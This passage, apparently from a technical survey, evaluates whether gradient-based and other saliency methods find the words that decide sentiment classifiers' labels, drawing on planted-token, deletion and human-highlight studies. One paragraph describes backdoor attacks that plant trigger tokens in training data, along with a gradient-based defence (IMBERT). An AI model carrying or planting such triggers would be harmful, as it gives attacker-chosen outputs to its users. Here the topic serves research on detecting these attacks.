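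Retraining has a serious drawback, because the final accuracy belongs to a different model. That accuracy shows whether the masked words carried information that the new model needed, but the original classifier may have ignored that information. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar criticism of F-Fidelity, a test that fine-tunes the model on damaged inputs. They argue that anyone auditing a deployed model needs to know about that model, not an adapted copy. Retraining also produces one performance curve for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the heatmap of a particular review is right.

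*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids retraining at every step by fine-tuning the model once to handle masked tokens, then using that model for both the predictions and the test. The procedure masks, for example, the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores, recomputes the scores on the masked text, and repeats until every token is masked. At each step, a statistical check tests whether the masked text still resembles the data the model was trained on. According to the paper, this kind of test can also be applied to a single text, though one text can't support a statistical conclusion. The developer has to train the classifier this way from the start, so the method can't show whether a heatmap from an ordinary sentiment classifier already in use is faithful.

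## Does it find a word that is known to decide the label?

Deletion tests leave it unclear which words the classifier relied on and whether its output changed only because the text had gaps. Planted-token tests avoid both problems because researchers train the classifier to depend on a token they chose and leave the text intact when they compute the saliency map. The gradient norm has its best results on these tests. In BERT, it ranked a single planted token first in 99% of texts. In an LSTM, it nearly always found a single token planted in a movie review, but it found only about half of the tokens planted in pairs.

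### How the test works

Bastings and colleagues used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. To make a planted text, they inserted special tokens at random positions in a randomly chosen text and set the label by a rule, regardless of what the text expressed. The tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", never occur in the original data. For example, "I went in expecting very little, but this film is superb" could become "I went in expecting #0 very little, but this film is superb", with a negative label, so a model that follows the rule has to disregard "superb".

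The researchers tested three rules.

| Rule | Planted tokens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" or "#1" | 0 for "#0", 1 for "#1" |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1", plus a context token | As above, but only if the context token is present |
| Ordered pair | Both "#0" and "#1" | 0 if "#0" comes first, 1 if "#1" comes first |

The two-token rules imitate patterns that real classifiers learn. BERT models trained on IMDB, for example, rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone doesn't indicate a negative review.

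The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger, so about one text in six followed the rule. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted only one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts and kept the original labels. This discouraged the model from treating any unfamiliar token as a signal.

They then trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and tested both on new planted texts. The models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate for every dataset and rule. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, because the words of the review are unrelated to the planted label. The accurate models must therefore be using the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

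Finally, the researchers ranked the tokens of each planted text by saliency. If the rule uses $k$ tokens, the precision for one text is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of planted tokens among the top } k}{k}$$

and the reported figure is the average over all planted test texts. The researchers also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list one must read, on average, to find every planted token. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

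### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The table gives the results for the L2 norm, with the precision of a random ranking for comparison.

| Dataset and rule | BERT precision | LSTM precision | LSTM mean rank | Random precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.06 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.10 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.51 | 15 | 0.10 |
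| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.50 | 22 | 0.01 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.52 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.54 | 26 | 0.07 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.56 | 13 | 0.06 |

BERT's precision is 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine settings. Its lowest is 0.87, for a token in context in long IMDB reviews. Even there the mean rank rounds to 2, so a planted token that missed the top two usually ranked just below them.

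These results are hard to reconcile with Toy 2, in which a strong word saturates and ranks last. BERT's predictions follow the planted tokens almost without error, yet those tokens have the largest gradients in the text. So a token can decide the label in a transformer without saturation shrinking its gradient.

Position bias can't explain BERT's success either. Kamp and colleagues found that BERT's gradient maps favoured certain positions when the texts contained nothing to learn. But a map that always marked the same position would rarely mark a token inserted at a random position, so the planted tokens must have affected the maps more than any such bias did.

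Research on backdoor attacks gives independent support. An attacker inserts trigger tokens into the training data so that the trained model gives a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. *IMBERT* (2023) describes a defence for BERT that looks for triggers among the tokens with the largest gradient norms. The defence identified more than 94% of the triggers from one attack, BadNet.

The LSTM did almost as well as BERT on single tokens in movie reviews, at 0.95 and 1.00. Its low scores are mostly for pairs, where precision is between 0.50 and 0.56 in all six settings. Values this close to one half suggest that the map marks one token of the pair and misses the other. The mean ranks fit this reading. In SST-2, where texts have about 20 tokens, you have to go down to the 11th or 15th ranked token to find both. For single tokens in toxic comments, precision was only 0.37, but the mean rank was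 2, so the token was usually near the top.

A low score for pairs could also mean that the LSTM used only one of the tokens. The accuracy check doesn't rule this out, because every planted test text contains a complete pair. A model that used "#0" or "#1" but not the context token would still score 100%. The stray single tokens in the training data discourage that shortcut, but the researchers don't report accuracy on texts that contain them.

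LIME's results make this explanation unlikely. On the same LSTM, LIME, which is based on masking, had a precision of 0.84 and 0.85 for pairs in SST-2. If only one token of each pair had affected the output, LIME's precision should have been only slightly above 0.5. The LSTM therefore responded to both tokens in many of the texts, and the gradient norm missed one of them.

### How the other methods did

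The table below compares five methods. Each cell gives the lowest and highest precision across the datasets. The gradient methods use logits, and integrated gradients uses a mask token as its baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 masked copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, pairs | LSTM, single | LSTM, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
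| Signed mean of gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The ranking of methods almost reverses between the models. Gradient × input always found the deciding token in the LSTM when the rule used a single token, but it did poorly throughout on BERT. The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and among the worst for pairs in the LSTM. On the same IMDB reviews, gradient × input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the LSTM's rule also required a context token. A method's success on one architecture or with single tokens is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another architecture or with pairs.

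The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For single tokens in IMDB reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zero vectors and 0.28 with the padding token. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

LIME needed many masked copies to work well. On BERT, its precision for single tokens in toxic comments was 0.67 with 100 copies and 1.00 with 3,000. The gradient norm reached 0.99 with one forward and one backward pass. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend it over more complex methods for BERT users who suspect that a simple combination of tokens determines the label. All the figures come from one trained copy of each model and a single run, so differences of a few hundredths may not be meaningful.

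### The choice of norm, mean, logit or probability

The L1 and L2 norms gave the same results for BERT. For the LSTM they differed noticeably only for single tokens in toxic comments, where the L1 norm scored 0.29 and the L2 norm 0.37.

It also made no difference to the norms whether the researchers differentiated the logit or the probability, as expected, because these models have a single logit and the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every token. The choice does matter for integrated gradients, because $p$ changes along the path and so does the factor. With the mask baseline, integrated gradients' precision for single tokens in IMDB reviews on BERT was 0.99 for logits but 0.80 for probabilities.

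Replacing the norm with the signed mean did much more damage. Across all nine settings and both choices of output, the signed mean's precision on BERT was between 0.34 and 0.46. For a gradient $\mathbf{g}$ with $d$ entries, the two scores are related by

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} g_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert_2 \cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{g}$ and a vector of ones. That direction has no obvious meaning in the embedding space, so $\cos\theta$ could as easily be negative as positive. A token with a very large norm should then get one of the highest scores in the text or one of the lowest, more or less by chance.

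When the signed mean didn't rank the planted token first, it ranked it near the bottom. For single tokens in SST-2, it ranked the planted token first in 41% of texts, and the token's reported mean rank was 12. The average rank in the other 59% must then have been about $(12 - 0.41)/0.59 \approx 20$, in texts of roughly 21 tokens. For IMDB reviews, the same calculation gives an average of about 223, in texts of roughly 240 tokens.

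BERT's design makes the signed mean even less informative. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry of a word's embedding changes nothing in the output. The rate of change in that direction is the sum of the gradient's entries, so

$$\sum_j g_{ij} = 0$$

for every token. If an analyst takes the gradient with respect to BERT's word embeddings, the signed mean is exactly zero in theory, and any ranking reflects rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Larger gradients tend to produce larger rounding errors, which would again push the planted token to one end of the list or the other. The LSTM has no such normalisation, and there the signed mean even beat the norm for single tokens in toxic comments, at 0.59 against 0.37.

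### A test where gradients found only 12% of the tokens

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) got a much worse result in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. In 30% of the SST training texts, they added the word "dragon" if the review was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. They then fine-tuned BERT and checked how often one of these words had the highest score. Gradients succeeded in 12.1% of cases and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

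Bastings and colleagues attribute these low figures to the signed mean, the average of each gradient's entries. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had defended using it because a norm can't distinguish positive from negative influence. Averaging is a poor choice for BERT, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, since Bastings and colleagues still found 41% to 43% of single tokens in SST-2 with the signed mean.

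The planted words may account for the rest. "Dragon" always appeared in reviews that were already positive, so BERT could often predict the label from words such as "superb" and had less reason to rely on "dragon". Pezeshkpour and colleagues didn't test how much the model relied on the planted words in this experiment, so "dragon" may have decided the label despite its low gradient score, or it may have mattered little. Repeating the experiment with the L2 norm, and measuring how often swapping "dragon" for "lizard" flips the label, would show which.

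The same team's work on ratings is closer to ordinary sentiment analysis, because the ratings were already in the reviews. They selected 100 IMDB test reviews that contain a rating and first confirmed that BERT used it. Removing the rating flipped the label in 9% of reviews, and inverting it (from 8 to 2, for example) flipped the label in 34%. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of reviews for gradients and 78% for integrated gradients. That is well above chance for reviews of this length, even with an averaged gradient. But removing the rating usually left the label unchanged, so in most of these reviews other words were enough for the prediction, and a map that ranked some of them above the rating would not necessarily be wrong.

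### Why BERT and the LSTM might differ

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because it has residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x} + F(\mathbf{x})$. The derivative is $I + F'(\mathbf{x})$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so part of the gradient passes through each layer unchanged, even where $F'$ is small or erratic.

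The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. BERT also has twenty times as many parameters as their LSTM (109 million against 5.4 million), extensive pre-training, and a different way of combining tokens. Noise alone doesn't easily explain why the LSTM's map reliably found single tokens in movie reviews but missed one token of each pair.

A network that needs both tokens could produce that pattern without any noise. If the output depends on the smaller of two signals, only one token gets a gradient, which would give a precision of about 0.5. The LSTM may have learned something similar, while BERT's attention may have combined the pair so that the output is sensitive to both. Adding residual connections to the LSTM and repeating the test would help decide between the two explanations.

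### From planted tokens to "superb"

BERT's results show that a gradient norm can find a deciding token, but "superb" differs from "#0" in ways that could matter. "Superb" appears in many contexts in BERT's pretraining data, and its embedding probably lies near those of other words of praise. A small change to the vector may leave it among words that the classifier treats in the same way. The embeddings of "#0" and "#1" have no meaning at first, and training must make the network respond to them in opposite ways. If the two vectors remain close together, the output has to change steeply between them, which would give the planted tokens unusually large gradients. Comparing the distance between these two vectors with the distance from "superb" to "dreadful" would test this.

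The planted token is also the only word that can help to predict the label, because the label is unrelated to the review. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the planted label contradicted the original one and got very similar results. A real review often supports its label several times over, and the gradient for each word of praise can then be small. Nobody appears to have published a version of the test that plants two or three tokens, each sufficient by itself, which would test redundancy directly.

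Context matters more in reviews, too. The context token only turns the rule on or off, whereas in real phrases "very little" reverses "positive", "fairly" weakens "good", and "expected" can turn praise into disappointment. The token-in-context rule is the closest of the three to such phrases, and BERT scored lowest on it in IMDB. Sentiment also comes in degrees, and there is no agreed ranking of the adjectives in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", so precision would be hard to define.

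### Planted names in a decoder language model

BERT processes a whole text at once, but most current language models are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in movie reviews for GPT-2, an early decoder model. They wanted a weaker and more realistic signal than those in earlier tests with planted tokens, which they describe as "extreme cases".

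The researchers built a version of IMDB with a two-sentence excerpt from each review. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. These reviews made up 0.3% of the data. At test time, they replaced the actor in each review with one of the planted names. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy.

| Reviews | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
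|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The names had a large effect but didn't always decide the label. The model still correctly labeled more than half of the positive reviews that contained the "negative" actor's name. When 1% of the training data contained a planted name, the model predicted the label linked to that name in every conflicting review. When 80% of an actor's training reviews had the matching label, accuracy on conflicting reviews still fell by four percentage points.

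Planting a realistic word therefore doesn't guarantee that the word decides the label. The name decides it in some reviews but not others, where the rest of the text does, so researchers would have to swap the name in each review to learn whether a saliency map should highlight it. Eshuijs and colleagues mainly investigated how GPT-2 uses the names, and found that a few attention heads in the later layers attend to the name and push the prediction towards its label before the model has processed the whole text.

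GPT-2 has residual connections, so if the conjecture about BERT is right, the gradient norm should also find planted tokens in GPT-2. The BERT results alone don't establish this. Decoders have a strong attention sink at the first token, and the gradient had mixed results on them in the deletion tests.

For decoders, grammar can also identify the word a map should find. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. A map does well if it places its scores on the verb's subject. The subject determines the correct form, but nobody trained these models to depend on it alone, the way Bastings and colleagues trained theirs to depend on their tokens. A model could therefore use another noun in the sentence to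 choose the right form, and a map that faithfully showed this would get a low score.

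## Should the highlighted words match those that people choose?

The highlighted words don't have to match those that people choose, because a classifier may not use the words that would convince a person. Researchers still treat human highlights as the correct answers, since in an ordinary review nobody knows in advance which word decided the prediction. In BERT, the words with the largest gradient norms overlap with human highlights more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

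### How people mark the words

In a widely used set of movie-review highlights from 2007, annotators marked passages that supported each review's label, but not necessarily all of them. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) included these reviews in a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights. For the 200 test reviews, two fluent English speakers were hired to mark all the supporting evidence, which took about five minutes per review.

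The original highlights cover about 9% of the text in the training reviews, while exhaustive highlights for a set of 50 reviews cover 19%. If the original highlights are used as the answer key, a saliency map loses points for marking a second phrase of praise that the annotator didn't need to mark.

The wording of the task also affects what people mark. Chiang and Lee gave crowd workers seven versions of the instructions for the same 100 SST-2 sentences. Workers marked 21% of the words when asked which ones, if removed, would lower their confidence in the label. They marked 45% after seeing examples with whole phrases highlighted. Stop words made up 10% of the marked words in the first case and 28% in the second.

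Some highlights are careless. In a preliminary trial, Chiang and Lee found that some workers, even ones with approval rates above 95%, marked only the first word of a sentence, which was often a stop word. They therefore chose workers by hand for the main comparison.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a saliency map ranks the tokens of "I went in expecting very little, but this film is superb" in the order "expecting", "superb", "film", "little", "this", "but", "is", followed by the other five. We take the top three as the map's selection. One annotator marks only "superb", and another marks "this film is superb".

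Precision is the share of the map's selection that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the map selected. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{number of words in both}}{\text{words the map selected} + \text{words the annotator marked}}$$

Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, corrects for chance agreement. Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which the map and the annotator agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Average precision uses the map's whole ranking of tokens instead of a cut-off. For each word the annotator marked, we take the share of tokens ranked at or above it that the annotator marked, then average these shares.

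| Human highlight | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| "this film is superb" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The longer highlight gives a higher F1 but a lower kappa, because a longer highlight is easier to match by chance. Three random tokens would average an F1 of 0.13 against "superb" and 0.29 against the whole clause. An overlap score therefore means little without the score of a random ranking on the same highlights. None of these formulas includes the classifier's output, so they measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

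### Two benchmarks with different rankings

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) concluded that gradient-based methods performed best overall. DeYoung and colleagues found that attention agreed best with people on movie reviews and that LIME did particularly well on faithfulness.

The table compares their overlap scores for movie reviews. DeYoung and colleagues tested the combined model, an LSTM on top of BERT, and reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. The other three columns give average precision from Atanasova and colleagues, with the L2 norm as the gradient score. They call the dataset "IMDB" in their tables, but it is the collection with the 2007 highlights. The CNN is a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words.

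| Method | BERT + LSTM | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.115 | 0.108 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 0.417 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Random ranking | 0.259 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Gradient, untrained network | not tested | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.106 |

On this task, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the gradient beats LIME on the BERT-based model. Scores are higher in the first column partly because its test reviews have exhaustive highlights, which also raise the score of a random ranking. Relative to chance, the gradient did better in the second column (2.4 times the random score) than in the first (1.5 times).

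The studies do contradict each other on the sentence-pair task e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues score LIME at 0.513 and the gradient at 0.416, while Atanasova and colleagues score LIME at 0.465 and the gradient at 0.615 on BERT. The difference could come from the added LSTM or from how each gradient was turned into one number, which DeYoung and colleagues don't specify.

The conclusions also rest on different measurements. DeYoung and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting between 1% and 50% of the tokens and recording the change in the predicted probability. Atanasova and colleagues masked up to 100% of the tokens and recorded the loss of accuracy. Their overall ranking averages five properties, including how consistent the explanations are between similar models and between similar texts. They did not test attention, so it could not have ranked first.

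On BERT, the plain gradient scored almost the same with the L2 norm (0.188) as with the mean (0.187). This is surprising, since the signed mean did so badly in the planted-token tests. The likely reason is that the software returned absolute gradients, which made the mean equivalent to the L1 norm. The values for gradient × input probably kept their signs, and using the mean instead of the L2 norm lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.118.

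In the LSTM column, the gradient beats a random ranking, but an LSTM with random weights does almost as well (0.106 against 0.108 for the trained one), so almost none of the overlap comes from what the network learned about sentiment. The network may give larger gradients to positions where people often find evidence, such as the end of a review. The trained LSTM was also a poor classifier, with an F1 of 0.57 on the sentiment labels compared with 0.86 for BERT, so the low overlap may be due more to the model than to the gradient method.

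In BERT, the gradient's overlap with the words people chose was more than twice the random score, and nearly all of that gain came from training. Yet masking words in order of their gradient norm did no more damage than masking them in random order (49.1 against 49.3, where lower is better). The results varied widely between training runs, so this is weak evidence that the map was unfaithful, but it shows that a map can overlap well with people's choices and still do poorly on a deletion test. Atanasova and colleagues also warn against treating agreement with people as a measure of faithfulness.

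In Chiang and Lee's test on single sentences, the gradient norm matched people's choices better than occlusion or LIME did. They let each method highlight as many words as people had marked on average, and scored it against whichever of three annotators it matched best. Across the seven versions of the instructions, the L2 gradient norm on BERT had a kappa between 0.39 and 0.42, occlusion between 0.26 and 0.34, and LIME between 0.27 and 0.33. The map in the worked example also had a kappa of about 0.4, and its top-ranked word was "expecting".

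A researcher could also favour either method by choosing the instructions given to workers. When workers considered the effect of removing each word, integrated gradients scored 0.47 and the gradient norm 0.42. When they had seen whole phrases highlighted, integrated gradients scored 0.34 and the gradient norm 0.41.

These studies all used classifiers trained for their task. With a prompted language model, the researcher must also decide whether to include the instruction's tokens, which no annotator of the review would mark. Lu and colleagues found that instruction tokens can have larger gradient norms than review tokens, so including them could lower the overlap with the annotators' choices even if the map ranked the words of the review perfectly.

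### Words that people leave out

*Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) studies a task in which a classifier must judge the opinion about one aspect of a restaurant or laptop. If a review praises the location and criticises the service, the right answer depends on the aspect in question, so it makes sense for the classifier to use words that express no sentiment.

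One study fine-tuned BERT twelve times on the SemEval 2016 reviews and compared the model's salient words with sentiment expressions that annotators had already marked. Its gradient score is the L2 norm of the elementwise product of the gradient and the embedding. Like the plain gradient norm, this score has no sign, but it also depends on the embedding's values.

Selecting every word in each sentence gives an F1 of 0.61 against the human highlights. Neither the gradient score nor LIME consistently beat that by more than a small margin when it selected a fixed share of each sentence. When Wagner and Foster used the human highlights to choose the best number of words to select in each sentence, the F1 rose to 0.81 for the gradient score and 0.84 for LIME. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how many words the methods selected. The methods also tended to select scattered words, whereas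 82% of the human highlights were single unbroken phrases.

The gradient score often selected words such as "food", "laptop" and "service", which aren't part of the sentiment expressions. The classifier may depend on these words to identify the relevant opinion, so marking them isn't necessarily a mistake.

Wagner and Foster also masked parts of the reviews and trained new classifiers on the masked text. The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers, all of which still received the name of the aspect.

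| Visible part of the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 84.6% |
| Only the relevant sentiment expression | 90.1% |
| Everything except that expression | 78.1% |
| Everything except all sentiment expressions | 72.8% |
| Nothing | 69.3% |
| Top quarter by gradient score | 79.3% |
| Random quarter | 72.2% |

Accuracy rose by 5.5 points when a classifier saw only the relevant expression, with the rest of the sentence masked. Wagner and Foster take this as a sign that the ordinary classifier doesn't use these expressions fully. But the masking also gives the classifier extra information. A person has already picked out the opinion about the right aspect, and when a neutral sentence contains no opinion, the whole sentence is masked, which is a clue that the label is neutral. The ordinary classifier may therefore make full use of a word like "great" but sometimes attach it to the wrong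 aspect.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

If a saliency map highlights "expecting" but not "superb", the map may be wrong about the model, or the model may really rely on "expecting". Human highlights can't show which is true, because they would be the same in both cases.

*Tell Model Where to Attend* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a laptop review whose writer is "fully satisfied" with the computer's performance. The map for a BERT classifier, scored by the absolute value of gradient × input, highlighted words such as "say", "I", "of" and "is". Cheng and colleagues describe such maps as a weakness of gradient methods on complex tasks, but their remedy was to change the model by adding a term to the training loss that rewards high scores for opinion words.

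The original model was relying on opinions about the wrong aspect. Its accuracy was 88.0% on one set of restaurant reviews, but only 43.0% on altered reviews with an added, opposite opinion about another aspect. The extra training partly corrected this, raising the second figure to 52.2%. But the test doesn't show that the model relied on "say" or "of", so the original map could have been wrong as well.

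Training a model to produce convincing maps can also change the maps much more than the model's behaviour. In *Saliency Learning*, Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have positive summed gradients on words that annotators had marked as evidence. In one event-detection task, the share of marked words with a positive sum rose from 62% to 99%. Removing those words then lowered the rate of correctly detected events by 41%, compared with 33% for ordinary training, so the network depended only somewhat more on them.

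There is a good case for not judging a saliency map by human highlights, because a map that showed only the reasons people would accept couldn't reveal a classifier's other reasons. Wagner and Foster's classifiers that saw none of the marked sentiment expressions still did better than those that saw none of the review.

A saliency map can mislead readers who think it shows the model's reasons for a prediction. If "expecting" is strongly highlighted but hardly affects the prediction, a developer may waste time collecting reviews without that word.

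### A replacement test

To tell a bad map from a bad model, the analyst can replace the setup word and the sentiment word in turn with natural alternatives and compare the changes in the logit. In the running sentence, "expecting" could become "knowing" or "anticipating", and "superb" could become "good", "long" or "dull". If $f(x)$ is the original logit and $f(x_{i \to v})$ is the logit with alternative $v$ in place of word $i$, the average change over $m$ alternatives is

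$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v} \left| f(x) - f(x_{i \to v}) \right|$$

Replacing a word, unlike deleting it, leaves a complete sentence, but the replacements must be comparable. Replacing "expecting" with a near-synonym and "superb" with its opposite would bias the comparison toward "superb". A language model could propose likely alternatives for both positions, so that the analyst doesn't choose them to suit a theory.

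The table shows four possible results for a map that marks "expecting" but not "superb". The logits are invented and, for simplicity, each word has only one replacement. The original logit is 2.0, so the label is positive.

| "expecting" → "knowing" | "superb" → "dull" | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −1.8 | The model relies on "superb", and the map misleads |
| −1.5 | 1.8 | The model relies on "expecting", and the map is right |
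| −0.5 | −1.5 | The model uses both words, and the map shows only one |
| 1.9 | 1.8 | Neither word decides the label alone |

When only "superb" matters, the map is a poor guide to what decided the label, though it may still be correct about the effect of tiny changes to the embeddings, as in Toy 2.

**If only "expecting" affects the prediction**, the map has found a real dependence. Whether the model is wrong to have it depends on how people would label the edited sentence. "I went in knowing very little, but this film is superb" is still praise, so a model that labels it negative has learned something it shouldn't have. But in "I expected a superb film", the verb matters to people too, so a model should respond to it.

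Both words matter, since replacing them separately lowers the logit by 2.5 and 3.5. The analyst should also replace them together. If the two effects were independent, this would lower the logit by 6.0, to −4.0. A very different result would mean that one word changes the effect of the other, which a separate score for each word can't show.

**Neither word matters alone.** The label may depend on other words, or several words may each be enough to support it. For example, "very little, but" may already signal that praise is coming. The analyst can replace longer phrases, or several words at once, until the prediction changes. Until then, the test doesn't support either the map or the annotator who marked "superb".

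The test's result depends on the alternative words chosen. "I went in expecting very little, but this film is dull" is grammatical but odd, because "but" leads the reader to expect praise, and the model may react to the oddness as well as to "dull". Trying several alternatives reduces this problem. One sentence also can't show how a method usually behaves, so a researcher comparing methods must repeat the test on many reviews and count how often each result occurs.

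## Which other attribution methods recover the sentiment words?

A replacement test can confirm that "superb" decided a prediction, but the analyst first needs a short list of words to replace. Several methods give a better list than the gradient norm on the two toy classifiers from earlier, Toy 1, which averages the words' sentiment values, and Toy 2, which adds up the tanh of each value. These methods may still fail on a trained network. For example, gradient × input is exact on Toy 1, but in BERT it may produce little more than rounding error.

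### Comparing a word with a vector of zeros

Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion can each estimate how much a word's embedding contributes to the logit, compared with a vector of zeros. They differ in how they make that comparison.

Gradient × input takes the slope at the real input and assumes that it stays the same all the way to zero:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$$

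Multiplying the gradient by the word's value takes no more computation than the gradient norm and restores the sign. Toy 1 is linear, as the method assumes, so the scores equal the contributions. In Toy 2, the slope at "superb" is 0.0099, and multiplying it by the word's value of 3 gives 0.030. "Little" gets 0.786 × (−0.5) = −0.393. The scores add up to about −0.36 although the logit is +0.533, so a reader of this map would think that "little" had made the review negative.

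Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average of $m$ slopes along a straight path from a baseline $\mathbf{b}$ to the input:

$$\text{score}_i = (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{b}_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f\!\left(\mathbf{b} + \tfrac{k}{m}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\right)$$

With a baseline of zeros, the average slope for "superb" in Toy 2 is 0.332, which gives the correct score of 0.995. The formula requires $m$ backward passes and gives "superb" a score of 0.70 with five steps, 0.90 with 16 and 0.98 with 100. Huang and Chan used 16 steps on their language models as a compromise between stability and memory.

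The method can fail when its baseline is not neutral. Suppose the analyst uses a mask token as the baseline, and training has left this token with a mildly positive value, $s = 1$. In Toy 2, "superb" then scores 0.995 − 0.762 = 0.233, every neutral word scores −0.762 and "little" scores −1.224. These scores correctly explain why the review is less positive than twelve mask tokens, but few readers would want that comparison.

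Occlusion simply makes the replacement and measures the difference:

$$\text{score}_i = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } \mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{0})$$

It needs no gradients but takes an extra forward pass for each word.

| Method | Toy 1: "superb" | "little" | "film" | Toy 2: "superb" | "little" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0099 | 0.786 | 1 |
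| Gradient × input | 0.25 | −0.042 | 0 | 0.030 | −0.393 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.25 | −0.042 | 0 | 0.995 | −0.462 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.25 | −0.042 | 0 | 0.995 | −0.462 | 0 |

Occlusion scores also depend on how a word is removed. If the analyst deletes "film" from Toy 1 instead of setting its embedding to zero, the model averages over the remaining eleven words and the logit rises from 0.208 to 0.227. "Film" then gets a score of −0.019, though it expresses no sentiment.

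### When words interact

Integrated gradients and occlusion agree in both toy models because each word adds its own amount to the logit. They can disagree when the effect of one word depends on another.

LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked copies of the text, gives a third answer in such cases. It chooses an intercept $b$ and word scores $\beta_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k \left( f(\mathbf{z}_k) - b - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ki} \right)^2$$

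where $z_{ki}$ is 1 if copy $k$ keeps word $i$ and 0 if it masks it. The weight $\pi_k$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. In Toys 1 and 2, if masking means setting an embedding to zero, the fit is perfect and LIME returns the same scores as occlusion.

The methods disagree on two small networks from earlier. In the first, which reads "this superb film is brilliant", either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. The second network outputs the smaller of two signals, with values of 1 and 3, so it needs both. The LIME scores below weight all four possible masks equally.

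| Method | Either word is enough | Both signals are needed (1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Occlusion misses both words when either one is enough. When the network needs both signals, occlusion assigns the whole output to each, so the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients handles the redundant words well, but when both signals are needed, it gives the larger one a score of zero. LIME splits the score evenly in both cases, so its scores don't distinguish between them. A phrase such as "not recommend" therefore still needs a test that changes both words together.

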